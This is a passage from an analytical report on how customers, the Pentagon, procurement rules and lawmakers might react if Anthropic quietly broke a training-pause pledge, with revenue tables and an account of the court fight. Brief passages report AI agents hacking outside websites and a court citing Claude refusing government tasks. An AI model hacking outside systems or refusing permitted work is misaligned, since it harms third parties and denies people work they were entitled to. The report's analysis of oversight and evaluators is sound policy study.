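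At the third-quarter rate, each 1% of revenue is worth about $170 million a quarter. If Anthropic lost that revenue, its costs would not fall in proportion because, as NDTV Profit notes, many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends on use. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the third-quarter loss to computing capacity that Anthropic had bought at short notice. With fewer customers, the company could have bought less of it, offsetting some of the lost revenue.

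### What buyers have asked for

Customers have already forced Anthropic to change a policy once, in a dispute over data. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5. Some customers previously had "zero data retention", meaning Anthropic kept nothing. The company wanted the records to detect attacks spread over many sessions and accounts.

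Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models on these terms, and that Microsoft restricted its own internal use. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. In August OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its models without keeping customers' data. Anthropic gave way at the start of September, less than three months after introducing the rule, and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention while it built a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy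 for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that an early version of that system reached customers in late November.

This episode shows that business customers can push back quickly and win. But the rule they resisted was a safety measure, so it gives less reason to hope that they would enforce a pause. Many of them put control over their own data ahead of that measure, though they weren't necessarily hostile to safety. Anthropic says that customers generally understood why it wanted the records, and the replacement still scans for misuse.

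Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists what more than 100 customers told the company while it designed the replacement. They wanted to hold the data themselves, under their own encryption keys, and to have their own staff review anything suspicious. One bank, evidently Wells Fargo, was pleased that "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". Stripe and Snowflake gave similar reasons. None of the customers quoted mentions the RSP, though one consulting partner came close, saying that responsible scaling also "comes down to architecture, not just policy commitments". Their silence on the RSP is only weak evidence of indifference, because Anthropic picked the statements and had consulted the customers about data rather than catastrophic risk.

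Willing similarly suggests that buyers ask where their data goes, who can see it and how long it is kept. Charles Radclyffe, who runs a software company, told ITPro that buyers should ask AI vendors about their critical suppliers and how much notice they give before major model changes. Reliability became a more pressing concern after Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June. A technology chief quoted by ITPro said that teams with a backup barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. In the Zapier survey, executives worried about moving their data, sudden price rises and depending on a single supplier. No published survey seems to have asked buyers whether they would leave a vendor that broke a promise to pause.

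Amodei has argued that safety attracts customers, telling Fortune that enterprises want models that people can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This is plausible, but it concerns how a model behaves in use, and starting a training run early would not change the Claude that customers already have. If Anthropic had skipped alignment work to start early, the next model might be less dependable, but customers would discover that by testing it, whether or not they knew about the breach.

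Two sources give a little support to the idea that buyers also care about Anthropic's wider promises. Inter Capital, an investment firm, claims that the company's governance and safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers check governance before they sign. It offers no evidence for this. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that mishandling AI safety could damage its brand, but the filing lists more than 90 pages of risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely that damage is.

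Individual users may matter to Anthropic beyond what they spend themselves. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's S-1 as describing people who try Claude and then "become advocates within their organizations". Someone who admires Anthropic's principles might stop recommending Claude at work after a breach, even if the purchasing department never hears about the breach. Anthropic would then lose some future contracts while keeping its current ones, and that loss would be very hard to measure.

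### Revenue after Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's revenue rose sharply after it withdrew its 2023 promise on 24 February. Before it filed the S-1, the company mostly published a run rate, which is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year. Galileo Research (2026) lists the run rates for February and April, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the one for late May. The quarterly figures come from the S-1 and its amendment, and multiplying them by four makes them roughly comparable to the run rates.

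| Date or period in 2026 | What Anthropic reported | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Run rate | $14 billion |
| 6 April | Run rate | Over $30 billion |
| Late May | Run rate | Over $47 billion |
| April to June | Revenue of $11.56 billion | $46 billion |
| July to September | Revenue of $16.96 billion | $68 billion |

(Anthropic had told investors in October that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and the amended S-1 replaced that figure.)

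The run rate more than doubled in the eight weeks around the policy change. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that in April, Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in data from Ramp, a corporate card company. These figures rule out a mass departure, but some customers may still have left.

Suppose customers worth 2% of revenue had left in protest by the second quarter. Without the protest, Anthropic's revenue that quarter would have been about $11.8 billion instead of $11.56 billion, an increase of 149% over the previous quarter instead of 144%. Nobody could have predicted growth precisely enough to notice the difference.

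Anthropic's figure for customer loyalty has the same problem. The company reported "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much in total. That figure can hide lost customers. If ten customers each spent $1 last year, and one leaves while the other nine now spend $10 each, total spending rises from $10 to $90, so retention is 900% even though a tenth of the customers left.

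Growth can also hide the reaction of customers who stay. A buyer that disliked the February change might have increased its spending fivefold instead of sixfold. Some businesses probably never heard about the change, or saw no practical difference because Anthropic did not stop selling anything or alter its data terms that day, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would respond to a lie.

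### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Shetti and Basil report in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* that revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. Growth also slowed in dollars, from about $6.8 billion of added revenue to $5.4 billion. If customers were slowly leaving over the broken pledge, the effect might show up in these figures.

Observers have mostly blamed other things. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. He wrote that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. But Astra can explain only a small part of the quarter's slowdown, because OpenAI was still preparing to launch it at the start of September.

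Mowshowitz also mentioned the data retention rule, which Anthropic discusses in the S-1. Its timing fits much better, since it applied for most of the quarter, and it kept some regulated businesses from using Anthropic's best generally available model. But Anthropic does not appear to have published an estimate of the lost sales. A customer that refused Fable 5 could also have kept using an older Claude model, and Anthropic would then have lost only part of that customer's spending.

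The Financial Times, as relayed by Business Standard, reported that Meta and Microsoft were using their own tools more. Five customers supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so if one large buyer moves work in-house, Anthropic's growth can slow noticeably for reasons unrelated to trust.

Anthropic turned some business away itself. It told investors that 5–7% of its revenue had come from distillation, in which developers train their own AI systems on a more advanced model's outputs, and that it had cut this back substantially during the quarter. If that share refers to second-quarter revenue, losing all of it would have lowered third-quarter growth by about 5 to 7 percentage points, or slightly more if distillation would otherwise have grown. Growth fell by 97 points, so the cutback explains only a small part of the drop.

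Price probably played a larger part, though it is hard to say how much. Axios reported a backlash against AI bills in June, including a consultant's story about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Forrester, which advises corporate buyers, wrote in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that some organisations had already pulled back over usage costs. Cheaper models were also improving. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the developer platform Vercel reported that open models, which anyone can download, processed more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers may have been moving simpler work to cheap models while keeping Claude for harder tasks. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20%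 in September, which would itself have reduced revenue slightly at the end of the quarter.

None of these explanations for the slowdown involves the dropped pledge. Mowshowitz's omission of it is the most telling, because he had accused Anthropic of breaking its promises and had read the S-1 closely, yet he attributed the slowdown to models, data terms and perhaps the season. Growth was also fastest in the quarter immediately after Anthropic dropped the pledge, which makes the pledge harder to blame. Still, nobody has published interviews with a representative group of customers who cut their spending, so these explanations are educated guesses about motives.

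Customers may already be coming back. Investor Gavin Baker said growth accelerated in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Mowshowitz expected a strong fourth quarter because he thought Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. If they are right, usage billing also lets Anthropic win back lost business within weeks of releasing a better model.

### How customers might respond to a quiet breach

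Regulated businesses have the best reasons to leave. Suppose that in spring 2027 it emerged that Anthropic had secretly begun its delayed training run in December. A bank's security chief would have to consider which of Anthropic's other statements the bank had taken on trust. Anthropic says that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission "and never will". A customer cannot easily check this claim because, like the date of a training run, it concerns what happens inside Anthropic. The new storage system reduces the problem because the bank holds the records and the keys, but Anthropic's models still have to process the bank's prompts. The retention dispute showed that banks and law firms will refuse a very capable model when they are uneasy about their data.

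The danger to Anthropic would be much greater if an incident followed the breach. For example, thieves might steal a model that Anthropic had trained before finishing its promised security work, then use it to attack banks. Some of the victims would be Anthropic's customers, and angry victims have cost other companies the most when they were also customers. Those customers might not be able to count on compensation. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint reports that Anthropic limits its liability in its terms of service and has warned that it may be unable to insure itself against a catastrophic incident. A bank that stayed would have to explain to its regulator why it still trusted Anthropic. Losing just one of its five largest customers would cost Anthropic about 5% of its revenue on average.

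Without an incident, most customers would have little practical reason to leave. Claude's performance, price and data terms would not change. Many would probably welcome getting the next model sooner, since more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak. A customer that left on principle would have to pay to rebuild its software around a rival's model, and rivals such as OpenAI and Google have broken safety promises of their own.

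Customers seem more likely to stay than leave if the breach concerns only the timing of a training run. The complaints that have visibly moved business customers so far were about privacy, price and quality, which affected their own work. So the 30-day retention rule probably lost Anthropic more business than an exposed breach of the training delay would, unless the exposure also gave customers specific reasons to distrust how Anthropic handles their data.

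## Government contracts and the dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic said in its S-1 that government contracts made up less than 1% of its revenue. One percent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $330 million. Its best-known government deal, with the US Defense Department, was worth up to $200 million in total, which is about what Anthropic took in every 26 hours in the third quarter.

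Anthropic could therefore lose all its government customers without much damage to its finances. But a government can also discourage other companies from buying, as the Pentagon did in 2026 after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

By early 2026 the American military was using Claude in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the military may have used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

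Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday 27 February to drop the limits. If Amodei refused, Anthropic would lose the contract and Hegseth might declare it a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports that, according to the S-1, the Pentagon also suggested it could force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

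Amodei refused. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" in a post reproduced in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

The deadline fell three days after Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause. Staff had been reading drafts of the new policy for at least three months, so the ultimatum probably didn't cause the withdrawal. Anthropic kept two limits that the Pentagon was fighting hard, even though in the same week it loosened a limit on its own development that no large customer opposed.

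In March the Pentagon made the designation official. It used two different laws, which later mattered in court. Adevărul reports that the decision cancelled Anthropic's military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using its technology.

The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models during the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By mid-June, when Anthropic was also fighting new export restrictions, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. Fortune (2026) quotes the announcement as saying that the department would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". Hegseth wrote that the department had kicked Anthropic out of the building "forever".

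### Two courts disagreed about the motive

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately and won the first case in August. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company, in violation of its right to free speech. She also saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

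Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sets out the majority's reasoning, with evident disapproval, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with ClaudeGov, its version of Claude for government, after installation. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems. They held that the law covers a supplier that might manipulate its software even without malicious intent.

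The majority agreed that the law protected Anthropic's public statements and that the designation seriously harmed the company, but found "no causal connection" between the statements and the designation. In their view, Hegseth acted because contract negotiations had failed.

The appeals court's version is more discouraging for a company wondering whether to keep an unpopular limit. In that version, the Pentagon designated Anthropic because negotiations failed, so quietly refusing to drop the limits was enough. If the Pentagon was instead retaliating for public criticism, a supplier could keep its limits and avoid trouble by staying quiet about them. On either account, the Pentagon punished Anthropic in a dispute over limits that the company had kept.

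### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

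Courts rarely grant such requests, but Anthropic has a better chance than most because one judge dissented and the ruling is hard to reconcile with the California decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because that court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December, so the designation remains in force.

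On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. When asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said "Not for sort of war activities" and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do. He did not rule out other uses or describe any.

Civilian use is harder to establish. Trump's order applied to every agency, and Adevărul reports that the California case also concerned this broader ban. Anthropic's founders wrote in the prospectus's opening letter, quoted by Freedom Bunker, that the company already works for federal agencies, many states and allied countries. They gave child services, social security administration, cybersecurity and intelligence collection as examples. The present tense suggests that some federal work continued despite the order or resumed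 after it, but the founders did not name the agencies or give amounts.

### Would defence officials welcome a pause?

The Pentagon may not punish a pause in the same way, because a pause affects a customer differently from a limit on use. A limit on use stops the Pentagon from doing something it wants to do now, with a model it already has. Michael was objecting to such limits when he complained that Anthropic's terms of service ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who supplies the Department of War "besides weapons developers". If Anthropic delays a training run, it isn't telling the military how to fight, and the military keeps whatever Claude service it has while waiting longer for a model that nobody has used yet.

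Defence officials probably wouldn't care about a short training delay. Anthropic had disclosed such a delay in the S-1 on 26 October. When Michael explained on CNBC nearly four weeks later why the company was still a risk, he talked about its terms of service. This is weak evidence, since he may not have known about the delay, and Amodei's essay came ten days after the interview. But the Pentagon has also moved most of its AI work to other suppliers, so it would lose little by waiting.

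The Pentagon might partly approve of the delay. Anthropic says it delayed the run partly to protect its model weights from theft, and defence officials have an interest in keeping those weights away from foreign spies. In May, Michael himself called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and fixing security flaws. Someone who takes that view might prefer that Anthropic not build its next model until it can protect the weights.

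Anthropic received no visible reward for its restraint with Mythos. By one account, the company held the model back from February to June, and the Pentagon imposed the designation during that time and kept it in place. Officials may have thought better of Anthropic in private, but they did not change how they treated it as a supplier.

They might well resent a longer pause, particularly if Anthropic justified it by warning of catastrophe. The appeals court majority had treated Anthropic's concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy as support for the designation. In November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full court to reject Anthropic's petition, pointing to the company's statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic's opponents are already using its safety warnings against it,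 and a long pause would give them another to use.

The worst reaction would come if Anthropic stopped serving existing models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether, after the ruling, a cloud provider would become a supply chain risk if it said it would cut off a government for not paying its bills. If that is a serious question, a supplier that might withdraw a model during a war because it considered the model too dangerous would be in a much weaker position. The Pentagon might also revive its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Forcing a company to keep supplying an existing product seems easier to justify under that law than forcing it to train a new one.

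None of this gives Anthropic much reason to fear the Pentagon's reaction to a quiet breach. Secretly starting a training run early would take nothing from the military, and the company has little goodwill left there to lose. A breach could still hurt Anthropic in court, where the majority worried about what the company might do to a model while training it out of the government's sight. If Anthropic had lied about its training, the government's lawyers would have a stronger argument against trusting it.

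### Buyers with more reason to care about honesty

Civilian agencies and allied governments don't share the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and their purchasing rules cover a supplier's honesty. US law requires federal contractors to have a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets public bodies exclude a supplier for professional misconduct that casts doubt on its integrity, including dishonesty.

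Anthropic would earn no credit under these rules for halting, because the rules set a minimum standard and don't reward a bidder for being unusually careful. Openly revising the commitment is not dishonest, so it should not hurt Anthropic's bid. Quietly breaking it might count as dishonest, and a rival bidding for the same contract would have a strong incentive to point that out.

Even then, exclusion seems unlikely. Contracting officers mostly worry about fraud, bribery and failure to deliver on earlier contracts. They would struggle to treat starting a training run a month early as comparable, unless Anthropic had also made the false statement to the agency. British officials may exclude a supplier on this ground but don't have to.

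More specific rules for buying AI resemble what banks and law firms ask for. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to protect government data when they buy AI and to avoid depending on one vendor. It did not tell them to check whether a developer keeps its promises about catastrophic risk. An agency following that guidance could object to Anthropic's data terms, but it would have no particular reason to check when the company began pre-training.

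National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, care much more about that subject. In August 2024 Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after their release. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government that covers cooperation with Britain's institute and possible uses of Claude in public services.

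Staff at these institutes would probably take a quiet breach personally, since they rely on Anthropic to be frank with them. But the institutes are not significant customers, and their agreements with Anthropic mainly cover research and model testing, so an early training run might not violate them. The institutes also need Anthropic's cooperation to do their work, so they have reason to avoid falling out with the company. They would most likely ask for more access and warn colleagues in other ministries. Anthropic could lose some contracts with allied governments as a result, but these are part of the same 1%.

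### How official hostility reaches other customers

Anthropic has more money at stake in its commercial business, which the designation affects through federal contractors. Some federal contracts include clauses that apply the supply chain law to the contractor and its subcontractors. Under those clauses, an engineering firm that uses Claude on government work may have to identify and report every such use, and stop if the Pentagon tells it to. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says lawyers will have to judge case by case whether the restriction extends to a contractor's ordinary office work.

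That uncertainty probably drives away some customers that the restriction doesn't cover. A firm with both military and civilian business might find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove where it uses it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues more broadly in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

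Anthropic says the exclusion has damaged its reputation and cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul notes that no court has confirmed the figure. Anthropic is also suing over the exclusion, which gives it an incentive to estimate high. But even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract, so if Anthropic is roughly right, most of the lost business was outside that contract. As with the dropped pledge, Anthropic's rapid growth would hide such a loss in its accounts.

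In the S-1, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, says the company also warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts. A customer that doesn't disapprove of Anthropic might still do any of these, only to avoid building software on a model that the government could tell it to remove.

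Anthropic also warned investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, writes that this could include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions against its staff. The company's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could also attract antitrust scrutiny. The Italian article *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) adds that, according to the filing, political pressure could affect which models Anthropic releases and whether business partners keep working with it. Losing partners would be serious for Anthropic because it makes nearly half its sales through three cloud companies that also want government business.

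Prospectus warnings are weak evidence that a danger is likely, but this one is more credible than most because some of what it describes had already happened. Anthropic also told investors that it expects to keep speaking out about AI policy, so it evidently thinks it can bear the consequences.

The share price doesn't show how large that cost is, because the drop on the morning of Michael's CNBC interview can't reasonably be blamed on him. Before the market opened, Anthropic's shares were trading at about $87.63, roughly 10% below the previous day's close, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained that it was "maybe not the day to be on CNBC". But the shares had already fallen a long way from their first-day peak of $115.10, and Michael was repeating a position that investors had known about since March.

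Anthropic faces these political risks mostly because it is outspoken about safety, and a breach would not add to them while it stayed secret. If the breach were discovered, officials who already dislike the company would have real grounds to investigate it. Stanciuc reports that the S-1 discloses a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and the commission's job includes pursuing companies that deceive the public. A rival might be punished less for the same deception, since Anthropic has warned investors that it could face enforcement that similar companies would not.

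## Influence on lawmakers and rival companies

Anthropic wants Congress to regulate every frontier AI company, including itself. It also hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices voluntarily. Both goals will be harder to achieve if people stop believing that Anthropic means what it says about the dangers of AI.

### Why expensive actions are persuasive

A company that asks for regulation has a credibility problem, because rules can also protect it from competitors. It can address this by making a sacrifice that a company without its beliefs probably wouldn't make.

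Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is sincere and a 50% chance that it is exaggerating the danger for profit. She thinks a sincere company would take some expensive precaution with 80% probability, and a cynical one with 20%. If Anthropic takes the precaution, she should raise her estimate that it is sincere to 80%, because (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. But if the precaution is so cheap that a cynical company would take it with 60% probability, her estimate should rise only to 57%.

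Amodei made a case of this kind in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, questioned what sort of company Anthropic was. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser ones. He added that Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control and supports limits on chip exports that some of its most important business partners dislike. He also cited the Mythos delay and the dispute with the Pentagon.

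According to Mowshowitz, Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of these. The November training delay is the easiest to criticize this way. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a post accusing Anthropic of missing its schedule and rebranding the delay as "heroic moral restraint". A company that was merely late would have good reason to give the same explanation, so the delay is weaker evidence than the Pentagon dispute.

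### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy the "Race to the Top". The company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it is commercially possible, and then "market-like forces" push other companies to match it. Much of the pressure comes from recruits, and sometimes customers and journalists add to it. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

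He admits that the strategy has a cost. A leading company can pull the others up with more force, but by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field. (He thinks the strategy still works from behind, only less well.)

Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices. If the best practices in the industry are still inadequate, somewhat better practices might not make up for a faster race. The commentator Liron Shapira goes further in a debate quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). He accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried, but argues that by building AI anyway they make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

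### What rivals copied, and what they didn't

Rivals copied the idea of a written safety policy. OpenAI published its own three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic counts this among its policy's successes, according to thezvi. Anthropic deserves credit for being the first company to adopt the idea, though METR was already developing it.

The best recent example of Anthropic's influence is from September 2026, when Amodei promised to let embedded evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged to do the same. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six technology companies, recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

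The Race to the Top predicts this, but OpenAI had other reasons to agree. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that leading companies' AI agents had recently hacked into outside websites, and that both companies wanted to look cautious before selling shares to the public. OpenAI was also arguing that it needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate. Anthropic's example probably affected the timing and form of the pledge more than OpenAI's willingness to make one. Promising to admit evaluators also requires a company to give up fairly little, at least until the evaluators find a problem.

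The pause commitment did not spread in a lasting form. In its first policy, OpenAI said it would stop developing a model whose risk stayed at the highest level despite safeguards. In 2025, it added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. Anthropic's own policy had a similar escape clause, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise.

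Whether rivals copy a practice probably depends on how much it would set them back. Publishing a policy takes some staff time, but a company that matches a pause loses ground to every competitor that doesn't. Public pressure seems strong enough to spread the easier practices but not pausing, which matters most here.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after trouble with its own agents. Anthropic announced its training delay two months later, so it has little basis for claiming that OpenAI followed its example.

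### How much credit Anthropic deserves for state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws resemble Anthropic's 2023 policy, but neither includes its promise to pause.

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei claimed that Anthropic "played a key role" in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. The public record partly supports him. The legislature's findings in SB 53 describe published safety frameworks as a practice that major developers had already established voluntarily, and Anthropic published the first such framework. The company also endorsed the bill shortly before the final votes, while industry groups opposed it. But the findings refer to developers in general, and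 Newsom's office emphasised the recommendations of an expert panel he had convened.

The clearest official acknowledgement of Anthropic's influence concerns changes that weakened SB 1047, an earlier and tougher Californian bill. In August 2024 its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said he had accepted several amendments that Anthropic proposed. They narrowed the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

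In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul's office said that RAISE built on California's framework, so Anthropic deserves at most some indirect credit for it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had worried publicly that an earlier version of RAISE would burden smaller companies. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, alleges Anthropic tried to weaken legislation in both states. Wiener's amendments give some support to the allegation about California, though Anthropic would say it was making the bill workable.

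These laws also leave companies a lot of freedom, because each company writes the policy it must follow. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

### What Anthropic is asking Congress for

In his November essay Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes most of them, and Hot Air summarises the rest:

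1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, on the model of bank supervision.
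4. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds with safety requirements for each. It would block any model that crossed a threshold without meeting them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

The fifth principle is close to Anthropic's abandoned 2023 promise, except that the government would enforce it on everyone. This fits Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise, since a legal duty would bind its competitors too. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause.

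Some safety researchers think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't yet reliably tell which models will be dangerous, so official approval might only make dangerous work look safe.

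### The draft bill that leaked in October

Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was much weaker than what Amodei later proposed. The details below come from *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

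| Subject | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that the model poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | An agency can block models that lack the required safeguards, without showing imminent danger |
| Evaluators | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | They come from the government or hold a government licence |
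| State laws | Overrides the main frontier AI laws, including SB 53 and RAISE | States can go further in most areas |

A rival bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would override mostly the same state laws, but Hashim considers it stronger than Anthropic's draft because it sets standards for evaluators and makes dangerous models easier to block. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that statement only if it counts as a strong law itself.

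Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would revise the section on state laws. He said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to have become legislative text. Mowshowitz reproduces Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

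Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to limit the government's powers. According to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI pointed out that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse emergency shutdown authority. After its year with the Pentagon, Anthropic could reasonably fear this. In October Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than FRONTIER in important ways.

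By 30 November Bullock had become much harsher. He praised Amodei's essay but said that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay described. He predicted that the company would go on opposing strong legislation. He also suggested that somebody turn the essay into a bill to test whether Anthropic would support it. If it did, Bullock said, he would start to see the company as a basically good actor again.

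### Accusations of regulatory capture

Critics on the right have long suspected that Anthropic wants rules in order to control its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti, who reported the remark, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere.

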